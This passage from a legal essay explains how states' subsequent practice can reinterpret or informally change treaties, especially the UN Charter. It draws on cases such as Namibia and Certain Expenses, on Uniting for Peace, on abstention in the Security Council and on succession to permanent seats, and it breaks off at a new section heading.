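When deciding whether practice counted as interpretation, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), its highest tribunal until vacancies halted its work in 2019, looked for a "concordant, common and consistent" series of acts. The International Law Commission treats those qualities as a guide to how much weight practice deserves, not as minimum requirements. In principle, a single act can be enough if it shows that all the parties agree, though it often won't be.

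Practice that meets the test can give a rule a meaning somewhat different from its wording. The Commission cites Article 5 of the 1944 convention on civil aviation, which doesn't appear to require charter flights to get permission before landing on the way. But states have long demanded permission, and they now generally read the article as requiring it. Another example is a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which provides that medical vehicles "shall" display the red cross or an equivalent emblem. After attackers in Afghanistan singled out marked vehicles, Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States covered the emblems. The Commission thinks that such practice may show that "shall" leaves some discretion in exceptional circumstances. This example is more tentative than the charter flights, since six states alone can't establish the agreement of all the parties.

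A failed attempt to change a treaty's text can also be evidence of its meaning, usually against the new reading. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), an investor argued that a treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus already gave it access to a form of arbitration found in Bulgaria's other treaties. The two governments had tried and failed to renegotiate the treaty's provisions on disputes in 1998, and the arbitrators inferred that neither government thought the existing text went as far as the investor claimed. This is awkward for parties to a charter that is hard to amend, because proposing an amendment suggests that the present text doesn't allow what they want. If the amendment fails, an opponent can cite the proposal against them.

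### Members or organs

All ten states sit on the lake council, so its actions are good evidence of what they accept. Many other organs, such as the UN Security Council, include only some of their organization's member states.

Conclusion 12, one of the conclusions that the UN General Assembly annexed to its resolution, covers the charters of organizations. Under it, the parties' own practice may "arise from, or be expressed in" what an organ does, as when every member votes for a resolution that adopts a certain reading. An organ's practice may also contribute to interpretation in its own right. The International Court of Justice relied on such practice in 1962 when it read the word "expenses" in the UN Charter broadly.

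An organ can also get its charter wrong. The charter of what is now the International Maritime Organization reserved at least eight seats on a safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the organization's assembly passed over Liberia and Panama, whose huge registered fleets mostly belonged to foreigners. The Court advised in 1960 that the assembly had misapplied the charter, partly because the vote departed from the settled practice of the organization and its members, who used registered tonnage when they applied other provisions of the same charter.

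Article 5 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* partly determines how much an organ can do without the agreement of all the members. It applies the convention to the charters of organizations "without prejudice to any relevant rules of the organization", and lawyers commonly count an organization's established practice among those rules. If they are right, an organ's established interpretation of its charter can carry legal weight without meeting the test in Article 31(3)(b).

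Arsanjani concludes in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, a report for a learned society of international lawyers, the Institut de droit international, that a reading of the UN Charter is authoritative once the members generally accept it, even if some disagree. The Charter's drafters deliberately gave no organ the sole power to interpret it authoritatively, so each organ interprets it in its daily work. Johnston (2022) is stricter, arguing in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, a doctoral thesis on the law governing the use of force, that a single UN member can prevent subsequent practice or agreement from producing a reinterpretation.

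Under the stricter view, changing the UN Charter's meaning through 31(3)(b) takes the agreement of all 193 members, while a formal amendment can pass over the objections of dozens of ordinary members. The informal route is therefore harder in theory. The stricter view fits the wording of the Vienna Convention better than Arsanjani's does, but hers is closer to how UN organs behave, because they don't poll the members before applying a clause. She finds that organs have been cautious with provisions that specifically limit their powers, and she gives new restrictions on members' rights as an example of something that would need a formal amendment.

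### When silence is acceptance

The rule on silence makes the requirement of full agreement much easier to meet. Under conclusion 10, not every party has to take an active part in the practice, and a party's silence may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction".

The best-known case is *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). A 1904 treaty between France, which then ruled Cambodia, and Siam, now Thailand, set their border along a watershed. French officers then drew a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam received the map and did not object, either then or when France later acted as if it owned the temple. The International Court of Justice held that a government in that position had to respond if it disagreed, and awarded the temple to Cambodia.

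Silence is most informative when the same governments protest at similar conduct. Governments usually complain when police stop and search an embassy's car, which the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids, but they generally don't complain when the authorities tow an embassy's badly parked car. Because they protest at searches, their silence about towing suggests that they don't consider it a breach.

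A party can't accept a reading it doesn't know about. Under conclusion 13, nobody may presume that a state accepts an expert committee's interpretation of a treaty merely because it didn't answer. This protects states with small foreign ministries, which can't reply to every document that a treaty body issues.

Suppose one of the lake charter's ten governments has never commented on video attendance. If its minister attended meetings where a vote cast by video blocked a closure that the government wanted, it had a strong reason to object, and after a few years its silence will probably count as consent. If it skipped those meetings and nobody sent it the minutes, its silence would show very little.

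A member that does nothing thus blocks a formal amendment but may end up bound by a new practice. A government keeps its veto over the charter's meaning only if it notices the new reading and objects in time, and objecting can harm its diplomatic relations.

### Words whose meaning can evolve

The meaning of a treaty term can change without a new agreement. In 1858 Nicaragua and Costa Rica signed a treaty that gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan, a Nicaraguan river, for purposes of *comercio*. Nicaragua argued that the word meant trade in goods, as it had in 1858, so the treaty gave Costa Rican tourist boats no right to use the river. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009).

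The Court described two ways in which a treaty can come to mean something that the parties didn't have in mind when they made it. Their later practice may amount to a tacit agreement to depart from their original intent, or they may have intended from the beginning to use a word whose meaning could change. The Court decided the case on the second basis. *Comercio* was a generic term, the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve, and they had made the treaty for a very long period. The Court therefore presumed that they had meant the word's meaning to evolve, and read it as now covering services such as carrying passengers.

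Judge Leonid Skotnikov rejected that reasoning but reached the same result through practice. Tourist boats from Costa Rica had used the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had never protested. If Nicaragua had protested when the first tourist boat arrived, the agreement Skotnikov inferred from this practice would never have formed. The Court's argument would have been unaffected, because it bases the new meaning on consent that Nicaragua gave in 1858. This difference is large for a charter with a unanimity rule, because a member can't veto an evolving meaning that it has, in theory, already agreed to.

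An obvious objection is that the intention is a fiction, because nobody in 1858 was thinking about tourism. The Commission partly accepts this. It says that interpreters work out the "presumed intention" by the ordinary methods, and that it is not a separate original will for them to discover. It takes no general position for or against evolving meanings. In cases since the 1970s, courts have tended to fix the meaning of narrow, technical terms, such as the "mouth" of a river, at the date of the treaty, and to let the meaning of broad terms, such as "natural resources", develop.

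Practice can also stop a meaning from evolving. A 1929 treaty makes airlines liable for a passenger's "bodily injury", and in *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991) the US Supreme Court had to decide whether this covered purely mental harm. It looked at how the parties had acted since 1929 and found that most still understood the phrase as physical injury only. Arato (2011), in *Subsequent Practice and Evolutive Interpretation*, argues that for this reason interpretation by practice and evolutive interpretation are sometimes mutually exclusive, and that the hard question is which to use when the evidence is ambivalent. The choice matters because a court that relies on the nature of the word can update a treaty against the parties' present wishes, whereas relying on their practice leaves them in control. Arato (2015), in *Accounting for Difference in Treaty Interpretation Over Time*, notes that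 lawyers often claim human rights treaties can evolve without the parties' continued consent, although formally the same rules of interpretation govern every treaty.

Judges sometimes admit that the difficulty of amendment influences them. In 2009, when the New Zealand Court of Appeal interpreted the 1980 convention on child abduction, one judge observed that revising it was "simply impracticable" because so many states would have to agree. The convention therefore had to keep pace with society through interpretation.

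In the lake charter, "vessels" very likely covers uncrewed boats, even if the one member that operates them objects, because it is a generic word in a treaty with no end date. No theory of evolving meaning will allow "thirty" to mean a larger number, because it is not a generic word.

### The article that the Vienna conference deleted

The Commission once tried to settle whether practice can modify a treaty as well as interpret it. Article 38 of its 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention would have let parties modify a treaty by practice "establishing the agreement of the parties to modify its provisions". The wording closely follows the rule on interpretation. The only real difference is what the parties agree about, and the same conduct could be evidence of either kind of agreement.

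Governments debated the draft article at the Vienna conference in April 1968. Some feared it would cause constitutional problems at home, since a government might become bound by terms different from those its parliament had approved. The conference voted to delete the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions.

The deletion didn't prohibit modification by practice. Many writers concluded that the conference had left the question out of the convention, and that customary law still allowed such modification. International courts have mostly avoided saying that it does. In a 2002 boundary case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the International Court of Justice said that such a change "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but it has never explicitly found that one took place. Even in the temple case, it left open whether the line on the French map departed from the watershed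 in the treaty.

Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 7, from 2018, parties that agree on something or follow a common practice in applying a treaty are presumed to intend to interpret it, not to amend or modify it. The conclusion adds that states and courts have not generally recognized modification by practice. In defense of this position, the Commission argues that informal means should not circumvent a treaty's amendment procedure and that treaties would be less stable if practice could easily modify them.

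The presumption limits what courts call a modification more than it limits how far practice can change a treaty. The Commission acknowledges that courts' reluctance to find a modification goes together with giving parties wide scope to interpret their treaties, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. The classification still matters because a court with power to interpret a treaty usually has no power to amend it, and a national parliament may have a right to vote on an amendment but not on a new interpretation. In 2001, for instance, members of the German parliament claimed a right to vote on NATO's new strategic concept. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the claim because, in its view, the governments had developed the meaning of the North Atlantic Treaty without amending it.

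### Where interpretation ends

Buga (2018) argues in *Modification of Treaties by Subsequent Practice* that practice can diverge so far from a provision that it no longer interprets the provision but in effect modifies it. In Buga's account, practice can alter, supplement or even terminate treaty provisions, under defined conditions that keep the result strictly in line with what the parties want. The argument rests on consent, since states make treaties by agreement, Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets them amend treaties by agreement, and an agreement shown by conduct is still an agreement. Calling a large change a modification is also more candid than pretending that the text always allowed it.

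Others hold that practice can only interpret a treaty, not change it. The American lawyer Sean Murphy, whose work the Commission cites, contrasts the solemnity with which states conclude treaties with the informality of practice. An amendment clause strengthens this objection. Members that wrote down a demanding procedure presumably meant it to matter, and changing the treaty through practice would let officials do what the clause reserves for governments and parliaments acting together. The EU's court takes this position on the EU treaties.

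The British lawyer Ian Sinclair considered the line between interpretation and modification "difficult, if not impossible, to fix" in practice. Governments rarely say which they are doing, and they have a reason to call it interpretation, since a modification may require parliament's approval. According to Murphy, however, states acknowledge modifications more openly in diplomacy than in court.

Suppose that the Council closes the lake for thirty days, the limit in the lake charter, and then votes on the last day for another thirty. The clause is ambiguous about whether the limit applies to each closure or to the total. If all ten members accept the renewal, their practice resolves that ambiguity, which is interpretation on any of the three views.

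Next, the Council starts routinely voting for a second closure on the same day as the first. The text still barely allows this, but the limit no longer restricts the Council much. Sinclair's doubt is justified here, because one lawyer could call the practice an interpretation and another a modification, and neither would be obviously wrong.

Finally, the Council orders a single closure of ninety days. No meaning of "up to thirty days" includes ninety, so if all ten members agree, they have agreed on a different rule. For Buga the clause may now allow ninety days, while for Murphy the closure becomes unlawful on day thirty-one unless the ten states amend the charter. A court applying conclusion 7 would probably try to avoid choosing between these views, perhaps by treating the decision as three consecutive closures adopted in one vote. If one member had objected from the beginning, Buga, Murphy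 and the court would all have to accept that practice had changed nothing, because the parties would not have agreed. The line between interpretation and amendment is therefore hard to draw only in cases between these extremes. Numbers, dates and lists of members leave much less room for interpretation than words like "peace" or "present".

### Three courts

Whether practice counts as interpretation depends largely on which tribunal decides. Arato compares how the WTO's Appellate Body, the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights treat subsequent practice. He uses the strict Appellate Body as a control and calls the other two courts' approaches "radically expansive".

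In a long dispute over bananas, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a later agreement as extending an obligation beyond its time limit. It reasoned that applying a rule means working with existing obligations, not creating new ones. This strictness may have come more from the treaty than from the judges. The WTO's dispute rules forbid rulings that "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, and only the members can adopt authoritative interpretations, which requires a three-quarters vote.

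The International Court of Justice has no such instruction. It tends to look for specific practice by the states concerned, then stretch the text to fit that practice and call the result interpretation. Some lawyers read its 1971 opinion on abstentions in the Security Council as accepting a modification without calling it one. The Commission finds the gap between the two courts' tests of practice "more apparent than real", which seems to conflict with Arato's contrast. Both can be right, since two courts may ask for similar evidence and still differ over how far it allows them to depart from the text.

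The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly permits the death penalty. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the court accepted that practice could in principle remove that exception. It declined to find that this had happened, because the member states had chosen the normal method of amendment in 1983, when they wrote a protocol on abolition in peacetime. By 2010, when the court decided *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom*, the states had opened another protocol, which abolished the death penalty in all circumstances, and this time the court treated the protocol as evidence for the change. All but two of the 47 member states had signed it, and all but three of the signatories had ratified it. The court found that this level of support, together with a consistent moratorium on executions, was "strongly indicative"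 that Article 2 had been amended.

That is 42 ratifications out of 47, short of the unanimous agreement that Article 31(3)(b) requires. A court that took the same approach to the lake charter might accept the ninety-day closure with nine of the ten states in favour. The Appellate Body would probably have held the Council to thirty days even if all ten had agreed.

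## How the UN Charter has changed in practice

The European Court of Human Rights has final authority to interpret the convention it applies, so its member states had to accept its reading of the death-penalty clause. No tribunal has that authority over the UN Charter, and the Charter's accepted meaning has changed mostly through the daily work of the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Secretariat, the UN's staff under the Secretary-General. Some of these changes only extended the meaning of a broad phrase, while others produced a rule that the text seems to contradict.

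### Who interprets the Charter

At the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter in 1945, Belgium tried to establish who would have final authority to interpret it. Arsanjani describes three proposals. One would have given the General Assembly "sovereign competence" to interpret the Charter. Another would have sent disagreements between organs to the International Court of Justice, and required an amendment if the Court declined to answer. The third would have let any state in a dispute before the Security Council ask the Court whether the Council was infringing its essential rights. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed this proposal, and the Soviet delegate objected that it might put the Council in the position of a defendant. None of the three won enough support.

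The conference's legal committee instead unanimously adopted a statement that each organ would inevitably "interpret such parts of the Charter as are applicable to its particular functions". If two organs disagreed, they could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, consult a committee of jurists or hold a joint conference. An interpretation that was "not generally acceptable" would have no binding force. Members who wanted an authoritative interpretation for the future could amend the Charter.

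The American lawyer Louis Sohn later concluded from this that an organ's interpretation does bind once it is generally acceptable, and Arsanjani agrees. Strictly, that doesn't follow, because the committee made general acceptance necessary for a binding interpretation but not sufficient, and it pointed to amendment for interpretations meant to last. Sohn's conclusion describes what UN members have done since 1945 better than it describes what the committee decided. Nobody has fixed how many members must accept an interpretation for it to be "generally" acceptable.

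### Broad words and silences

Article 41 lets the Security Council order "measures not involving the use of armed force", which "may include" cutting off trade, transport, mail and diplomatic relations. In 1993 the Council used this power to set up a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. All fifteen members voted in favour, but China argued that states should create such courts by treaty and that this one "shall not constitute any precedent". About eighteen months later the Council created a second court, for Rwanda, and China abstained. Brazil voted for both courts, but protested the second time that the Council could not reinterpret its own powers by its own decisions. In 1995 the Yugoslavia court dismissed a defendant's challenge to its existence, reasoning that Article 41 gives examples, not a complete list. The words "may include" support that reading, so the departure from the text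 is small.

The Charter has no clause on leaving the UN. In 1965 Indonesia announced that it was withdrawing in protest at Malaysia's election to the Security Council, and the Secretariat removed its flag and name-plate. The Secretary-General replied that he hoped Indonesia would in time "resume full co-operation", and in September 1966 Indonesia told him that it had decided to do so. After consulting the members, the Secretary-General let Indonesia take its place again without the admission vote that Article 4 requires for new members. The members had in effect agreed to treat the withdrawal as a pause, which the Charter did not forbid.

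### Uniting for Peace

The Assembly's growing role in peace and security was harder to reconcile with the text. Article 24 gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" in this field. Article 11 lets the Assembly discuss and recommend, but it must refer any question that requires "action" to the Council. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it.

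In the summer of 1950 the Council could recommend military help for South Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. After he returned on 1 August, the Council could do little more about Korea. That autumn the United States and six other countries proposed the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under it, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can meet at short notice and recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

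The sponsors argued that the Council's "primary" responsibility implied a secondary one, which must belong to the Assembly. They said Article 12 limited only when the Assembly could act, and that it was free to do so once the Council had stopped. Among the supporters, Syria's delegate remarked, according to Arsanjani, that an Assembly power to use armed force "had not occurred to any delegation at San Francisco". Sweden's said that the Assembly had already gone beyond the letter of the Charter in earlier decisions, and called this a happy development.

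The Assembly adopted the resolution on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to five, with two abstentions. The Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia and Poland voted against it, arguing that it conflicted with several articles of the Charter. In 1951 the Assembly nevertheless declared that the government in Beijing had committed aggression in Korea. It recommended an arms embargo, and some 45 countries complied.

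Soviet opposition weakened once the procedure became useful to Moscow. Peters points out in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that the Soviet Union itself invoked it over the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council used the procedure to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The call counts as a procedural decision, so Russia could not veto it. Peters thinks this use put the procedure's lawfulness "beyond any doubts".

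That seems right for the Assembly's power to meet and recommend, but not for the clause on armed force. Arsanjani finds that the Assembly has never called for enforcement action under that clause, so members have accepted only some of the powers set out in the resolution.

### Peacekeeping and the bill for it

Peacekeeping forces appear nowhere in the Charter. Chapter VI covers peaceful settlement and Chapter VII covers coercion, and a lightly armed force that stands between two armies with their permission fits neither very well.

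The General Assembly created the first UN peacekeeping force in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, after France and the United Kingdom had used their vetoes in the Security Council. The force was to supervise the end of the fighting in Egypt. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld based its legality on consent. Governments would contribute troops only if they wished, and the force could enter a country only if that country's government agreed. He described the force as "para-military" in nature but without military objectives, and its soldiers could fire only in self-defence.

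The meaning of self-defence then widened in steps. Hammarskjöld's 1958 guidelines already let soldiers resist armed attempts to push them out of positions they held under orders. In 1973 the Secretary-General, Kurt Waldheim, proposed letting a second force in Egypt also resist forcible attempts to keep it from carrying out its mandate. The Security Council agreed, and the formula became standard. In 1993 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, told its force in Bosnia that self-defence included replying to bombardments of the "safe areas" where civilians had taken refuge. This was far from what self-defence had meant under the 1956 rules. The change is a good example of drift, although Council members voted on several of the steps.

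The main objection concerned money. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the Suez force, and both it and France refused to pay for a larger one in the Congo. Article 17 requires members to bear "the expenses of the Organization" in shares set by the Assembly. They argued that this did not cover spending on military forces, because the Charter left such matters to the Security Council. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the Court found by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the UN.

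The Court reasoned that the Council's responsibility was primary but not exclusive. It read the "action" that Article 11 reserves for the Council as coercive enforcement, which a force present by consent does not carry out. It also said that when the UN does something appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the act is presumed to be within its powers. Even if the wrong organ had acted, the UN might still be bound to pay the cost, much as a company can owe money on a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

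This presumption favours informal change. An objecting member has to prove that an organ exceeded its powers, but it can't bring the organ before the Court. Judge Percy Spender agreed with the result but rejected part of the reasoning. He did not see how a majority's practice could settle what the Charter meant for members who had never accepted that practice.

The Assembly accepted the opinion, but the two governments still didn't pay. Article 19 takes away the Assembly vote of a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions, and in 1964 the United States threatened to have it applied to the Soviet Union. To avoid the confrontation, the Assembly held almost its whole 1964–65 session without voting. The United States gave in in August 1965. The two sides later reached a working compromise: the Security Council sets up the forces, and the members pay for most of them through a separate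 assessment. The Assembly has not used Uniting for Peace to create a force since Suez.

### When both organs take up a dispute

Article 12 looks harder to get around than the word "primary". The General Assembly "shall not make any recommendation" about a dispute while the Security Council "is exercising" its functions over it, unless the Council asks.

In the early years, the Security Council and the General Assembly generally took up a dispute one after the other. From 1960, the Assembly passed resolutions on the Congo, Angola, apartheid and Southern Rhodesia while they were also before the Council. In a 1964 review, the Secretariat counted at least six apparent departures from Article 12 and found that no member had objected to any of them on that ground. It added that it would be hard to say the article no longer had legal force. A 1968 legal opinion explained the practice by reading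 "is exercising" in Article 12 as "is exercising at this moment". Under that reading, a dispute can stay on the Council's agenda for years without preventing the Assembly from making recommendations on it.

In December 2003, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel argued that Article 12 ruled out the request because the Council was already dealing with the conflict. In its *Wall* opinion of July 2004, the Court replied that a request for an opinion is not a recommendation. That would have been enough to reject the objection, but the Court added that the Assembly's practice, as it had evolved, was consistent with Article 12. It noted that the Assembly and the Council increasingly worked on the same matters in parallel, and that the Assembly often considered humanitarian, social and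 economic aspects as well as security.

Part of the old rule in Article 12 survives. In 1991 the Secretariat explained that the article still serves to keep the General Assembly and the Security Council from adopting contradictory recommendations at the same time. A member could probably still rely on it against an Assembly resolution that directly contradicted one the Council was about to adopt.

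### Abstention

The permanent members' right to abstain without blocking a resolution departs further from the Charter's wording. Article 27(3) requires their "concurring votes", and Arsanjani considers "affirmative votes" the most plausible ordinary meaning of that phrase. The equally authentic French text is clearer, because it requires the votes of "all" the permanent members. When the drafters wanted to count only members who voted, as in Article 18 on the General Assembly, they wrote "present and voting".

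There are textual arguments on the other side. The same paragraph of Article 27 requires a party to certain disputes to abstain, so the drafters accepted that the Council could sometimes decide without every permanent member's vote. The purpose of the veto also supports this side, since it protects permanent members from decisions they oppose, not from those they merely decline to support.

The practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto began before anyone had worked out a theory to justify it. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain to avoid defeating it, and asked that his abstention not serve as a precedent. In August 1947 the United Kingdom and France abstained on a call for a ceasefire in Indonesia. France doubted that the Council had authority in the matter but did not want to obstruct it. The Council's president that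 month, a Syrian, explained that by settled interpretation an abstention was not a veto.

Some elected members objected. In 1948 Argentina's delegate called abstention "a way of concealing the veto" and wanted permanent members who meant to give up their privilege to do so openly. The British delegate replied that institutions always develop their written constitutions through practice. In 1949 Egypt's delegate asked whether the Council could change the Charter by a method that the Charter did not provide. When a permanent member abstained on the admission of Israel that year, Argentina and Egypt denied that the Council had adopted the resolution. The president ruled that it had, and the Soviet delegate supported the ruling. Between 1946 and 1954 the Council adopted 64 non-procedural decisions with at least one permanent member abstaining.

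Enlarging the Council in 1965 reopened the question of whether a permanent member's abstention blocks a resolution. The old Council had six elected members and a resolution needed seven votes, so at least one permanent member had to vote in favour. The new Council has ten elected members and a resolution needs nine votes. If abstentions don't block a resolution, the elected members can now pass one without any permanent member's support. In April 1966 the Council called on the United Kingdom to use force, if necessary, to stop oil for Southern Rhodesia from reaching Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. Two permanent members abstained. Portugal protested that the whole problem needed "urgent examination" now that the Council had fifteen members.

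Gross (1968), in *Voting in the Security Council*, took such doubts seriously. The governments that negotiated the enlargement did not intend to change the requirement of concurring votes, and they did not clarify the effect of abstention, preferring, as Gross put it, "to leave the proverbial Pandora's box locked". To show how far practice had moved, he wrote out the text that would match it: nine affirmative votes "and without the negative vote of any of the permanent members". He also warned that a resolution might one day pass with all five permanent members abstaining, since four had already done so in May 1965. This nearly happened in December 1973, when a resolution about a Middle East peace conference passed with only the votes of the ten elected members, as four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote.

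The International Court of Justice considered the effect of abstentions by permanent members in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the *Namibia* opinion. The Security Council had asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was void because two permanent members had abstained in the vote on it. If the request was void, the Court had no authority to answer it.

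The Court began with a presumption, similar to the one from 1962, that a resolution is valid if a properly constituted organ passes it under its own rules and the organ's president declares it passed. It still examined the objection, because the objection challenged the Court's own authority. It found "abundant evidence" that, over a long period, presidents' rulings and the positions of Council members, especially the permanent ones, had treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution. Abstaining does not signal an objection, the Court reasoned, and a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". The Council had kept to this procedure after the 1965 amendment, and the UN's members had generally accepted it.

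The 1965 amendment left the phrase about concurring votes unchanged, and Gross and the Court drew different conclusions from this. Gross thought the members had kept the requirement of concurring votes, while the Court thought they had kept the practice of allowing abstentions. The Court's inference is stronger, because permanent members had already been abstaining for seventeen years when the Assembly adopted the amendment in 1963. But the Court relied on general acceptance of the practice, whereas the Vienna Convention's test requires the agreement of every party. In 1991 the UN Secretariat reported a widely held view among writers that the practice was a "de facto modification" of the Charter.

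South Africa also invoked the clause that obliges parties to a dispute to abstain. The International Court of Justice held that the clause applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation". Under this ruling, the Council can easily avoid the only abstention the Charter makes compulsory by not classifying a matter as a dispute.

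Governments no longer comment on voluntary abstentions. In November 1990, China abstained when the Security Council authorized the use of "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and no state questioned the vote.

The effect of a permanent member's absence is less settled than that of its abstention. When the Soviet Union stayed away from meetings on Iran in 1946, the British delegate saw no real difference between the two. In 1950 the Soviet Union argued that every decision on Korea taken during its boycott was invalid. The Council ignored this objection, even though it came from a permanent member. No permanent member ever objected in this way to the practice on abstention. None has repeated the boycott since.

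### Two seats under old names

Part of the Soviet complaint in 1950 was that the wrong government occupied China's seat. Article 23 still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the permanent members, but the People's Republic of China has held the first seat since 1971 and the Russian Federation has held the second since 1991. The members reinterpreted the list without amending it by treating both cases as questions about who speaks for an existing member.

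In October 1971 the Assembly decided, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions, that only the government in Beijing could represent China, and it expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taipei. The United States opposed the expulsion. Expelling a member under Article 6 requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where Taipei's delegate or the American one could have used a veto, but the Assembly alone can decide which delegates represent a member. If the vote decided only who represented China, then China never left the UN, and "Republic of China" in the Charter is just an old name for it.

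Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat on the Security Council without a vote. On 24 December 1991, Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its Security Council seat, with the support of the other states in the new Commonwealth of Independent States. The Secretary-General circulated the letter, no member objected, and the Secretariat changed the name-plate.

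Serbia and Montenegro made a similar claim in 1992, to continue Yugoslavia's membership, but failed. Other former Yugoslav republics disputed the claim, and the Security Council and the General Assembly told Serbia and Montenegro to apply as a new member. They joined in 2000. The contrast suggests that Russia's claim depended on the consent of the states with the most reason to contest it. Ukraine has questioned Russia's right to the seat since 2022, more than thirty years after the letter, but Russia still sits and votes there.

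### Clauses that members stopped using

The Charter's drafters expected the Security Council to have troops on call. Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements to supply forces, and under Article 45 they were to keep air units ready for immediate use. A Military Staff Committee drawn from the five permanent members was to help plan operations. The permanent members could not agree on how much each should contribute or where the forces should be based, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. Instead, the Council authorizes willing states to fight, as it did over Kuwait, or asks governments for peacekeepers one mission at a time.

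Arsanjani lists these articles as provisions that members have deliberately left unimplemented. Their disuse does not mean that they have lost their legal force. In 1992 the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, recommended reviving Article 43. The Council did not act on this, but nobody replied that the article had lapsed, and a government could still offer to negotiate an agreement under it.

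The rule for electing the Council's non-permanent members has changed more subtly. Article 23 requires the Assembly to consider "in the first instance" a candidate's contribution to peace and to the UN's other purposes, and also to aim for a fair geographical spread. In practice the Assembly considers only geography.

The "enemy state" clauses come closest to desuetude. Articles 53 and 107 exempt certain measures against the enemy states of the Second World War, including Germany and Japan, from the Charter's ordinary limits. In 1995 the Assembly recognized by 155 votes to none, with three abstentions, that the clauses had become obsolete, and in 2005 world leaders resolved to delete them. These declarations are much better evidence of desuetude than disuse alone. But no amendment has followed, so the clauses remain in the text and governments can still cite them. During a dispute over Taiwan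 in November 2025, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo cited them as allowing military action against a Japan that returned to aggression. Japan's foreign ministry answered that the clauses were obsolete, and China had voted for the 1995 resolution recognizing this.

### Self-defence against armed groups

Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The phrase does not limit the right to attacks by other states, though governments long tended to read it that way. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council cited the right of self-defence in two resolutions, and the United States invaded Afghanistan. From 2014 the United States and several allies bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Some of them argued that a state may act on another's territory when the government there is unwilling or unable to stop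 an armed group.

Syria protested in letters to the Security Council. The Non-Aligned Movement, with some 120 member states, has repeatedly declared that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret Article 51. Many other governments have kept silent, which could mean acceptance, indifference or reluctance to criticize the United States. The International Court of Justice hasn't settled the matter. In its *Wall* opinion, the Court described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, and in a 2005 case between the Congo and Uganda it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also justify self-defence.

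Johnston points out that the law on the use of force comes from the Charter, customary law, and a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. Changing one of these does not automatically change the others. If enough states accepted the wider claim as custom, a government could still argue that the Charter's own limits had not changed.

### The veto, burdened but intact

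Members have tried to limit the use of the veto since the Assembly's first session. In 1946 the Assembly asked the permanent members to consult each other so that the veto would not impede the Council, and in 1949 it called on them to use it with restraint. More recent efforts rely on pledges. By Peters's count, 121 states, including France and the United Kingdom, have signed a code of conduct against voting down credible action on genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. A French and Mexican statement on suspending the veto in cases of mass atrocity has the support of 104 member states, but France is the only permanent member among them. In September 2022 the United States promised to refrain from using the veto "except in rare, extraordinary situations".

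Resolution 76/262 of 26 April 2022 requires the president of the General Assembly to call a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The member that cast the veto may speak first. The resolution also invites the Security Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. It had 83 co-sponsors, including the three Western permanent members.

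China and Russia faced the first debate that June, after they vetoed a resolution on North Korean missile launches. At least eleven states called the occasion historic, a milestone or a landmark, and Liechtenstein hoped that having to answer to the Assembly would lead to fewer vetoes. This enthusiasm soon faded. In July, after a Russian veto on aid to Syria, Belarus, Cuba and Nicaragua criticized the debate as unnecessary. In October, after Russia vetoed a condemnation of its referendums in occupied Ukraine, the Council's special report was a single page on procedure, and hardly anyone in the debate mentioned the new mechanism.

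Peters argues that these developments are eroding the lawfulness of a veto that shields a state's own aggression, while accepting that permanent members keep the legal right to veto as they see fit. The evidence for this erosion is weak. The pledges are not legally binding and leave room for exceptions, and Russia and China have made none. The United States has vetoed several drafts calling for a ceasefire in Gaza since making its pledge. A permanent member now has to hear complaints about its veto in front of the whole UN membership, but the veto still blocks the resolution.

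### Why some changes held

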